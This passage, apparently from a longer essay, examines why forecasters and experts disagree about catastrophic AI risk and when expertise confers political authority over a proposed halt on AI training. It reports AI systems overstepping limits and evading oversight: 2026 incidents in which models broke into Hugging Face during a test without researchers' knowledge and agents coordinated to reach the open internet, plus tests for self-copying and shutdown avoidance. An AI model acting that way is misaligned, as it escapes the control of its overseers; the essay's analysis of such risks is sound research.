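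One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that AI systems had abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would raise their estimates of the risk. If years of progress passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, move a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points apart to about 21.5, closing roughly 5% of the gap.

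This 5% is an average over both possible answers, so it doesn't rule out evidence that would bring the groups together. A result that both sides consider unlikely could move one of them a long way and barely affect the average. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would settle the matter, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Still, the participants were looking for the most useful questions they could find, and learning the answer to one of the best would, on average, leave nearly all of the gap in place.

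The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Research that resolved one group's main doubts could therefore fail to change the other's views. Some of the most debated topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak cruxes for both groups.

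One strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take such a change as a sign that new information had appeared, though some might just follow their friends. In either case, the opinions within a group are not independent, so on Kelly's view their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Closer agreement about the next thousand years

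The groups were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

Both groups also thought there was around a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

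Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about speed, although the thousand-year question changed the list of harms as well as the period, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Agreement about the distant future is little help to a committee considering the halt proposal. There may be centuries to learn how to control AI if it will not overtake humanity until 2450, but if the date is 2045, the rules that legislators write now could decide the outcome.

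The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected broader differences in how the groups reasoned. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

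The disagreement about catastrophic AI risk looks like the kind Elga described, where opponents differ over a whole cluster of connected questions. A sceptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning has little reason to be impressed by a colleague who is good at constructing them. But both sides regarded tests of dangerous abilities as relevant evidence and accepted that an organisation such as METR could carry them out.

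### How much 22 people can show

The organisers deliberately recruited people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the gap in the collaboration is not an estimate of the gap among experts in general. The participants may also have been harder to persuade than most, because people who hold an extreme view have often already heard and rejected the main objections.

The two camps also differed in background. Nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists, many of whom probably knew the same people and had read the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed possible differences in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, while some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Any of these differences could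 help explain why the groups read the same evidence differently. If so, they still disagree about a fact, but one or both sides may be responding to something other than the evidence.

Eight weeks is a short time in which to change a view of the world, even if it is long for a study. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, or about four hours a week. The institute itself asks whether participants would have moved further if they had met in person, read more, or continued the discussion for longer, and nobody can rule that out. But the tournament had already failed to bring the views of a much larger and less hand-picked group closer together, so the extreme selection and small number of participants in 2023 cannot fully explain why the disagreement persisted.

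### What 272 experts disagreed about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a lighter form of deliberation, the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire, see anonymous summaries of each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The method can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition, but it gives experts much less chance to challenge each other's weak arguments than eight weeks of calls do.

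After three rounds, the experts still disagreed in three areas, and the researchers think the reasons differ. They describe the disagreement about who is exposed to harm as largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle resolve it, and the one about who should be responsible as "largely normative". For example, some companies provide the computing power or data that AI systems need. More evidence won't settle whether these companies should answer for harm that several interacting systems cause, because that depends on how much blame one attaches to a distant cause.

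The experts' middle estimates of the risks' severity were close together, but the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record to anchor an estimate, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime. That pattern fits a factual disagreement, because people have to guess more where evidence is scarce.

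The researchers' interpretation of the disagreement as "largely normative" is plausible, but their questions could not separate disagreement about values from disagreement about facts. They defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. Only obligation is a question about values. Two experts who agreed about what governments ought to do could have given different ratings because one doubted that governments had the skills to do it.

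The experts' figures for catastrophe are also high, partly because the study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause harm on that scale within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. For misalignment, they gave about 17%, or 9% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. The study didn't specify those measures, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. The figures may also be high because, as the researchers warn, people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. For some risks, as few as 34 people gave ratings.

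The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not. The 2023 collaboration gives limited grounds for hope, because it was better at showing where participants disagreed than at reducing their disagreement.

### The larger surveys

Surveys reach many more people, but they measure opinions before any debate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one version of the survey's question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation ran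 the survey again in 2024.

Results like these depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In the 2026 study that reports the AI Impacts figures, people attending a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event started. Their mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, and they answered at least two years after the AI Impacts respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and that different wordings produce substantially different answers.

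The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Participants answer questions rather than debate one another. Experts wrote out their reasons at length, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

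In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave one set of answers for a world of slow AI progress, where AI is no more than a capable assistant, and another for a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans. The tournament of 2022 had used a similar definition, so the medians can stand side by side:

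| Group and year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of five depending on how fast AI improves over the next few years. If progress is slow, their estimates are about the same as the superforecasters' in 2022, and if it is rapid, they are close to the AI experts' estimates from that year. Part of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will improve, as it was in the collaboration.

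The experts' written reasons point to another factual dispute. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some of them expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Research on AI systems alone is unlikely to settle whether governments would learn from such warnings, because that is a question about politics.

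Superforecasters rated smaller disasters as more likely than experts did, a reversal of the usual order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. So superforecasters in general do not think AI is harmless. In the tournament, they disagreed with the experts about harm on a vastly larger scale.

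### Whether the camps moved closer in 2026

Some of the figures suggest convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the panel's estimate without any scenario at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022 the AI experts estimated 0.35% and 5%. The estimate for 2030 has hardly changed, but the one for 2050 has fallen by more than half, towards the superforecasters' old figure. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the institute recruited the two groups separately and only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022. A different mix of people could produce the same fall without anyone changing their mind.

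Superforecasters now expect, if anything, faster near-term progress than experts do. In the previous LEAP survey, conducted in April and May 2026, both groups predicted when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In October 2026, Todd compared older forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

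Sceptics who misjudged the pace of AI may not become more worried, because the collaboration found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. Someone can be surprised by how well AI systems write software and still think that the systems won't want to harm anyone, or that people would stop them. Opinions about timing, however, do sometimes change quickly. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median estimate of the date by which there is an even chance of machines doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

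The incidents of the summer of 2026 are closer to the kind of evidence that sceptics said would change their minds. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Later reports described hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a September Bloomberg article, people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and these events brought their fears to public attention. But that account describes public debate, and sceptical forecasters may not have changed their beliefs.

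A sceptic could also remain unconvinced by the same incident. The agents showed that they could break into a company's systems, but not that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, let alone cause human extinction. A concerned participant might answer that a warning would look like this. Their disagreement is still about how far to reason from what has happened to what might happen.

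The ninth LEAP survey closed before the July disclosure, so it can't show how the incidents changed anyone's estimate. In September Bloomberg was still using that survey for its best available numbers. The same month the institute launched a dashboard that tracks AI risk almost continuously, but its forecasts come from AI models. The most direct test would be to ask the 22 people from 2023 again. Without something like that, any claim about whether the events of 2026 narrowed the gap is a guess.

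### How much of the dispute is persistent and factual

Among the few people who have argued about catastrophic AI risk at length, most of the measured disagreement looks persistent and factual. They estimated the chance of a defined event, understood each other's reasons, and finished nearly as far apart as they began. Some of the disagreement surely reflects incomplete deliberation, since more evidence will arrive by 2030 and nobody has tried a much longer debate. But by the participants' own estimates, one of the best pieces of evidence they could think of would close only a twentieth of the gap between them.

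It would be wrong to extend that verdict to AI researchers in general, a much larger group, because we don't know what kind of disagreement they have. Most of those who answered the AI Impacts survey have never spent eight weeks arguing with someone who disagrees. Their answers may be far apart because they haven't thought about the same considerations, and an hour of good discussion might change many of their answers.

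The precise numbers may also make the dispute look sharper than it is. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay its authors reposted in 2026, argues that estimates of extinction risk don't come from a validated model or method and may be only guesses. Its authors do not object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises LEAP. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that policymakers discussing AI risks also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Someone who thinks the evidence is weak on both sides could defend almost any probability.

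Two people could therefore agree that the evidence is thin and still give estimates of 0.12% and 20%, because one treats an unprecedented event as very unlikely until shown otherwise and the other does not. They would have different priors, in the terms of Aumann's theorem. They would still disagree about a fact, but sharing their evidence would do little to narrow the gap, since neither has much to share.

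The practical part of the dispute is the hardest to measure, because asking people for probabilities doesn't reveal it. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, starts by observing that people remain divided even though they share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. It sorts their differences into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. People who share that interest can still disagree about, for example, how much medical progress to give up for a small reduction in risk.

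Comments from the sceptics in 2023 suggest that the two camps may differ less on policy than on probabilities. One said that sceptics regard a 1% risk as high. Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This participant would presumably vote the same way on the halt proposal even if they accepted the concerned group's estimate. But these are remarks from individuals, and the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe was well below 1%, so the remarks don't show that the two camps would support the same law. Researchers could find out by giving both groups the same test as Ines and Omar, with a specific proposal to vote on.

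## When does expertise stop being a ground for authority?

The forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 were well informed and still disagreed widely at the end. If Ines and Omar's committee wanted to leave the halt proposal to experts, it would have to choose which experts to follow, and those it passed over could reasonably ask why. The answer depends on whether knowing more can give anyone a right to decide.

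### Authority as a service

Raz thought a government's legitimate authority rests partly on knowledge. He held that political authority exists for the benefit of the people under it, a view he called the service conception. According to his Normal Justification Thesis, a government has legitimate authority over people if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a developer who doesn't want to harm anyone already has a reason not to train a system that would escape control. If an agency is better than the developer at recognising such systems, the developer will act on that reason more reliably by obeying the agency.

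*Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise* (Hollebrandse, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, explains that Raz also set an "independence condition", which limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Many people would want to choose their own career even if an official could choose a better one, but few would claim the same freedom to decide whether to release a dangerous machine.

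The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that on Raz's view an authority must have expertise or be ready to defer to it. In an example she adapts from Estlund, a flight attendant panics during an emergency on a plane and shouts random instructions, which happen to get everyone out. The passengers did well to follow him, but he had no legitimate authority because he didn't know what he was doing. An agency that guessed the capability level at which to call a halt, and happened to prevent a disaster, would lack legitimate authority for the same reason.

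### What the experts lack

Darwall meant his example of a financial adviser as a counterexample to Raz's Normal Justification Thesis. Her client would save more wisely if he treated her advice as binding, so the thesis seems to give her authority over him, yet she has none. Darwall thinks this is because the client does not answer to her, and he holds that there are no "preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable."

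Darwall holds that all persons share a basic authority to make claims on one another, and that any right to command has to come from that relationship. An elected government can have such a right because elections let citizens hold each other accountable. A legislature could therefore forbid a developer to train a system, but a panel of forecasters could not, however accurate its forecasts were.

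Raz conceded that expertise counts towards authority only when it is combined with other considerations, such as the need to coordinate people or to draw a definite line where their reasons leave it vague. The capability level in the halt proposal would be such a line, since nobody thinks that danger begins at one exact level, but developers need to know where they must stop. Darwall still thought that expertise was the wrong basis for authority.

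Peter takes a position between them. She thinks Darwall distinguishes too sharply between actions and beliefs. People can accept blame for what they believe as well as what they do, for example when they ignore evidence right in front of them. Some of their beliefs are about what they should do. So if an expert really knows what a person should do, that person may be accountable for acting on that knowledge.

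This still doesn't distinguish authority from good advice, so Peter borrows an idea from the philosopher David Enoch. If someone reminds you that it is your grandmother's birthday, they point out a reason to call her that you already had. Drivers always have a reason to stop if somebody starts to cross, and a pedestrian "triggers" that reason by stepping onto the crossing. Expert advice usually points out reasons people already have, whereas a directive has authority when it triggers a reason, as the rule about which side of the road to use does.

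An order to halt training could work in this way. Several developers might each be willing to stop if the others did, and the order would give them all a reason to stop at once. But whether a developer has an underlying reason to stop depends on whether the danger is real, not on whether she believes it is. If the agency's authority comes from expertise alone, its authority over a developer who denies the danger therefore rests on the fact she disputes.

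### Acceptable to whom?

Estlund's "expert-boss fallacy" is the inference from "she would rule better" to "she has the right to rule". He thinks the inference fails because anyone who exercises political authority must be able to justify it in terms acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Even if the concerned specialists are the best judges of AI risk, an informed sceptic could accept that some people judge the risk better than others and still deny that these specialists do. If the sceptic's view is qualified, neither the specialists nor the sceptics have the right to rule on the strength of their knowledge.

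How demanding the requirement is depends on which views are qualified. Hollebrandse suggests on Peter's behalf that when someone has authority on a question, theirs is the only qualified view. But this would make the requirement almost empty, because the experts would have to satisfy only themselves.

Estlund uses the requirement to defend democracy. Everyone with a qualified point of view must be able to accept that democratic procedures do better than chance at finding right answers, and that they are the best, or nearly the best, of the procedures that do. Democratic decisions then bind people even when the decisions are wrong. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, objects that somebody would have to know which answers are right to say which procedure finds them. If anyone does know, the community could simply ask that person.

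Peter describes an authority dilemma. If legitimacy depends on getting the right answer, and someone is entitled to say what that answer is, a vote is unnecessary. If the vote is still worth holding, its value must come from something else, such as treating people as equals.

The objection needs a small qualification, because people can learn that a method is reliable without knowing the answer to the next question. But they can learn this only if someone has checked the method's past answers, and nobody can check a procedure's record on AI catastrophes.

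### Peter's two grounds of legitimacy

Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, distinguishes three kinds of theory, which base a decision's legitimacy on the facts about what should be done, on someone's justified beliefs about those facts, or on the will of the citizens. She raises an objection to each.

Peter objects to grounding legitimacy in the facts alone because nobody may be able to know them. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* (Prendergast, 2023) quotes her example of a British Parliament that blunders into cancelling Brexit. Suppose this was the right decision, but nobody at the time could have known it. If the facts alone make decisions legitimate, this one was legitimate and nobody could tell. Peter thinks legitimacy has to help people settle what to do, so at least one person must be able to judge whether a decision is legitimate.

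We can find out what citizens want, but what they want can be arbitrary. A majority might want to separate small children from their families at the border for reasons unrelated to the children's welfare. Peter thinks we know this is wrong and that majority support would not make it legitimate. Justified beliefs are accessible without being arbitrary, but on most political questions nobody's beliefs are justified well enough to settle the matter.

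She therefore combines beliefs and will, and ranks them. *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* is also the title of her 2023 book, which calls the result the epistemic accountability conception. If someone has authority on what should be done, the decision has to follow their judgement. If nobody does, the citizens' will decides. According to Hollebrandse, the book sets three conditions for this kind of authority:

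- **Evidence:** a robust body of evidence supports the person's claim, and the evidence fits together or could be made to.
- **Identification:** others can identify the person as an authority on the question.
- **Competence:** the person is competent on the question that needs an answer, and not just on a related one.

Peter illustrates the ranking with a town that wants a new bridge. The townspeople have chosen a design, but an expert engineer tells them it is unsafe. Peter thinks they have to defer to the engineer, even if they all prefer the design. In her 2016 version of the example, the decision depends only on whether the bridge is stable, and she says that voting on its stability would be redundant or "perhaps even crazy".

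Citizens find out by deliberating whether one answer is uniquely justified or several remain defensible. Peter requires contributors to be entitled to take part, to reason well, to have justification for what they claim, and to adjust their confidence when others disagree or offer testimony. If people still disagree after a debate that meets these standards, their disagreement undermines any claim to authority.

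Prendergast doubts that expertise needs to outrank the citizens' will. Parents who refuse a harmless vaccine against a dangerous disease usually care about their children's health but have the facts wrong. If they were properly informed, they would want the vaccine, so a vaccination policy follows from their own commitments. A parent who understood everything, reasoned perfectly and still refused would be very unusual.

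This is a good reply when the facts are known. It is less helpful for the halt, because what a properly informed Omar would want depends on whether the system would escape control, which the committee is trying to find out. The reply would have to rely on what people want given what they actually believe.

### Why should everyone have a say when nobody knows?

Peter (2016) argues for democracy without assuming that voters are good at finding right answers. The argument starts from a dispute over a minimum wage. Experts and politicians on a committee disagree about whether the policy would significantly raise unemployment. They have all considered the evidence, and none can show that another has made an obvious mistake. The same disagreement extends to parliament, universities, the media and families. Peter calls this a peer disagreement "writ large", and nobody is in a position to resolve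 it.

She counts people as peers if they regard each other as equally likely to be mistaken on this question, all things considered, even if their qualifications differ. Like Christensen and Elga, she thinks peers should move towards each other's views. Each of them is accountable to the others as well as to the truth, so an opponent's claim is a reason to reconsider even when reconsidering leads away from the truth. If Omar's estimate of 0.12% happens to be right, raising it after talking to Ines makes it less accurate, but he has still responded to her as he should.

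If deliberation doesn't produce agreement, a vote may have to follow. Peter compares the deliberation to a trial, which aims to convict only the guilty. A properly conducted trial may do justice even when the verdict later turns out to be wrong. She goes further on voting, arguing that when nobody has independent access to the right answer, a vote is legitimate if and only if people deliberated and voted in the appropriate way.

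Hollebrandse sets out a version of the argument in her 2023 book. If no one is an authority on a question, no citizen is more authoritative on it than another. Their judgements are then equally valid, and democracy is the best way to respect them.

The first step of that argument is weak. Two groups of specialists can be deadlocked while both know far more than the average voter, so the lack of a decisive authority does not make everyone equal. A committee drawn equally from both groups could settle the matter by majority vote, and it too would treat neither group as the authority.

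In 2016, Peter allowed that her argument might work without equal peers, as long as everyone gives the others some credibility. That seems enough to show that specialists should listen to other people, but not that everyone should have an equal vote. To justify an equal vote, she probably needs Darwall's moral premise that people have a basic authority over one another simply as persons. Peter is more cautious in her 2019 chapter, where she uses mutual accountability to explain how decisions can be legitimate without expertise, but says that this is no argument for democracy or any other particular institution.

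### The three conditions and the halt proposal

The halt proposal currently does badly on the evidence condition, because the two camps in the 2023 collaboration trusted different kinds of evidence and no result so far has reconciled them. The camps could share evidence on the narrower question of what a system can do, since both accepted tests of dangerous abilities as relevant.

Whether this is enough depends on what "could be made to fit together" means. If it means that the evidence would fit together given unlimited time, most questions of fact will meet the condition. If it means that people could fit together the evidence they already have, the question of overall catastrophic risk will not.

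It is also hard to identify experts on this risk, because neither superforecasters nor AI specialists have a track record in forecasting human extinction. METR or a similar organisation is at least one candidate that both camps would accept.

The competence condition is harder to meet because deciding whether to halt AI training involves several questions. Someone who knows whether a system would escape may not know whether foreign developers would carry on training, or how much medical research a halt would delay. Even with all of these answers, the committee would still have to judge how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. More research on AI systems would leave most of these questions unanswered.

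But the competence condition may become easier to meet as the evidence improves. Peter stipulates that stability is the only factor in the bridge decision. Real bridges also cost money and spoil views, but an engineer's warning can still settle the matter because nobody wants a bridge that will collapse. If experts could establish that a system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a halt would remove that risk, few people would still argue about the lost research, though they might well if the established chance were 1%. So the competence the committee needs from its experts depends partly on what the experts find.

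For now, the proposal as a whole seems to be for citizens to decide, though specialists may have authority on some of its parts. The American bill divides the work in a similar way, leaving the technical rules to a new department. The match is imperfect because the department would also decide whether to approve systems as safe, and expertise is weakest on that question.

When experts disagree about the risk, a legislature can impose a halt on training without proof of danger, or reject one without proof of safety. A developer might object that no government may restrict training without expert agreement, but Peter rejects this kind of reasoning because it would make every directive illegitimate once expertise ran out.

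### Valid contestation and mere contestation

For Peter, expertise stops being a ground for authority when people "validly" contest the experts' claims. If any objection were enough, experts would almost never have authority, since someone disputes almost every claim. In an interview with the writer Richard Marshall, she says that disagreements matter in this way when they are compatible with everyone having responded rationally to limited evidence.

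Peter gives examples in which she thinks people may give a view less weight because someone reached it carelessly, even if they normally regard that person as a peer. In one, two scientists disagree about a hypothesis. One has double-checked the data and calculations and asked an assistant to do the same, while the other was short of time and admits to running the numbers through a standard program. In another, some members of a committee have thought through the evidence and can defend their conclusions, while another member is following a gut reaction.

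By these standards, the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration looks valid, because the debate had not exposed an obvious mistake on either side. The surveys of AI researchers are weaker grounds for switching from experts to procedures, because most respondents had not debated the question thoroughly.

Suppose a company responds to a worrying test result by repeating that the science is uncertain, without saying what is wrong with the test. This is mere contestation, however often the company does it and however many people it persuades. The company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't make them invalid. A company with a lot to lose may also be the first to notice a flaw in the test.

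The standard gets harder to apply if evidence permits only one rational degree of confidence, as Christensen believes. At least one camp in the AI dispute would then have misjudged the evidence, so the dispute would not strictly be a disagreement among people who had all responded rationally. Peter's test is more useful if it depends on whether deliberation has revealed such an error, because neither camp can use an error nobody can find to dismiss the other.

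### Does the switch come too abruptly?

Hollebrandse objects that Peter's view gives too much weight to a small change in expert opinion. He describes three cases. In the first, every expert favours option X and the government adopts it. In the second, almost all experts favour X but a small minority persistently favours Y, so the citizens vote, and they choose Y. In the third, the experts are split in the same way, but the citizens choose Z, which no expert supports. According to Hollebrandse, Peter would have to call all three decisions equally legitimate. Hollebrandse thinks the decision for X is the most legitimate and the decision for Z the least.

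Peter could answer that the vote for Z is illegitimate if its supporters ignored the experts' objections, since her standards for deliberation require them to respond. Hollebrandse replies that people can meet those standards more or less well. He thinks a decision about Z is more legitimate when the debate that led to it contains better reasoning, so legitimacy comes in degrees.

The cases are uncomfortable for Peter, but they don't clearly show that legitimacy comes in degrees. Choosing Z may seem merely unwise, and an unwise decision can still be legitimate. Peter also has a better answer than the one Hollebrandse gives her. Peter told Marshall that even where experts cannot identify the right decision, they can still rule out some wrong ones. If the experts who dispute X and Y have good grounds for agreeing that Z would fail, Z should not be on the ballot. With the halt, the two camps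 might agree that a particular safety test is worthless. A legislature could then choose whether to impose a halt, but it should not choose one that exempts any developer who passes that test.

This makes the switch less abrupt, because the experts lose their claim to choose among the remaining options but keep a claim to rule others out. It doesn't help much when most experts are nearly certain and only one or two serious colleagues disagree. Someone would then have to decide how much dissent is enough to trigger the switch, and Peter's three conditions do not specify an amount.

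### Should a government try harder before a large decision?

Hollebrandse also thinks that decisions with large consequences require more legitimacy than small ones. A town choosing between a tennis court and a basketball court can just vote. A government considering whether to lift a lockdown, which might cause many deaths, should rely on expert authority if that authority can be established. He supports this with Raz's two conditions. Such decisions are often so complex that most people would do better to follow an authority than to judge for themselves.

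Hollebrandse deliberately says "possible", whereas Peter asks only whether authority is available. Peter treats the early COVID-19 pandemic as a clear case of authority because almost all experts agreed about what to do. Hollebrandse asks about the period just before they agreed. He thinks a government could sometimes have suspended judgement and waited for the experts, instead of turning immediately to the citizens' will.

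Peter expects expertise to fall short because political decisions are complex, while Hollebrandse treats the same complexity as a reason to defer to experts. Both can be right about different cases, since specialists may be able to answer some complex questions that most citizens can't, while no one may be able to answer others. The evidence from 2023 suggests that no one can currently give a reliable estimate of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

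Waiting is also harder to justify for AI than it was for the pandemic. Epidemiologists could learn from new cases every day, whereas the forecasters in 2023 expected the answer to even one of their best questions to leave most of their disagreement unresolved. The committee cannot suspend judgement without adopting one side's policy in the meantime, because developers will either carry on training, as the sceptics would like, or stop, as the concerned group would like.

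Hollebrandse's argument still gives the committee a reason to try to narrow the disagreement before it votes. It could commission tests that both camps accept in advance, pay for a longer adversarial collaboration, and ask the experts which options they can jointly rule out. It should also set a date for the vote. Without one, the side that benefits from the current policy could keep asking for more research.

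### Who decides that expertise has run out?

Someone has to judge whether the three conditions hold, and people may disagree about that too. If experts make the judgement, the committee needs to know which experts are qualified to make it. Hollebrandse's proposal that experts check whether lay people's contributions to a debate meet Peter's standards has a similar problem. If the experts disagree about a contribution, it seems "meta-experts" would have to decide, and if the meta-experts disagree, a further group would have to judge between them.

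Hollebrandse answers that no theory of democracy can resolve every conflict, and that the citizens' will has to decide when disagreement persists. He would also let citizens deliberate about whether the evidence is good enough, who counts as an authority, and whether that person is competent. This stops the regress but weakens the separation between Peter's two grounds. Dorota Mokrosinska had already pointed out in a review of Peter's book that lay people choose which experts to trust partly by social signs such as reputation, which depend on social consensus. The citizens' will is therefore involved even when expertise is supposed to take priority. Hollebrandse agrees and sees this as an opportunity to make experts answer to the public.

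Peter's identification condition may be another way to stop the regress. An expert has authority only if others can identify them as an authority. If careful people still can't agree on who the authorities are after a proper debate, the condition probably fails, and the decision passes to citizens without any need for meta-experts. This fits Peter's view that legitimacy must rest on something people can judge.

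A company could then defeat real expertise by confusing the public about who the experts are. To prevent this, someone has to decide which disputes over expertise are valid, and people can dispute that judgement too. The problem hardly arises in the bridge case, because the engineer's critics would have no relevant expertise. It is serious for AI, where both camps include people who could plausibly claim to know the subject.

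In practice, a legislature usually decides whether to delegate a question to specialists or keep it for itself, and it can get this wrong. If it keeps a question that specialists could have answered and ignores their expertise, Peter would count its decision as illegitimate for that reason. But the specialists would commit the fallacy Estlund identified if they claimed the authority to overrule the legislature just because they were right. They would have to persuade voters, the legislature or a court, and Kappel has doubts about all of these procedures when the facts are in dispute.

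## Which experts count, and how far must they agree?

Suppose the committee calls two specialists before it votes on the halt proposal. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Most members can't follow the technical arguments well enough to tell who is right, so they have to decide which specialist to trust. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem and asked whether people who remain novices can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another.

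### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman thought they sometimes can, and he listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people who judge experts, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of self-interest or bias
- each expert's record of being right

The arguments themselves are of limited help to the members, because many of the premises are "esoteric", Goldman's term for statements that only a specialist can check. The members can still watch the debate, and if one witness answers every objection while the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick and fluent answers, because coaching can make a witness sound well informed. Watching the debate would probably not separate the two sides on AI, since each group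 in the 2023 collaboration could summarise the other's case well and still rejected it.

Agreement from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Let H be the claim that a system above the capability level would escape control, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. Their joint testimony supports H to the extent that it would be likelier if H were true than if H were false. That ratio is the product of two others:

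[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

Suppose X is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Her testimony then doubles the odds of H, so a member who started at even odds now has a confidence of 2/3. If Y is equally reliable and has checked the question himself, his testimony doubles the odds again, and the member's confidence rises to 4/5. If Y copies whatever X believes, his testimony adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he agrees with her only 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. A hundred followers like Y would also add nothing, so the larger camp may have the weaker case.

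Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered what those institutions consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers in the field trust the holder's methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the holder can forecast a catastrophe.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

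He thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices are unlikely to settle an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give novices better-justified beliefs.

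### What an ordinary citizen can check

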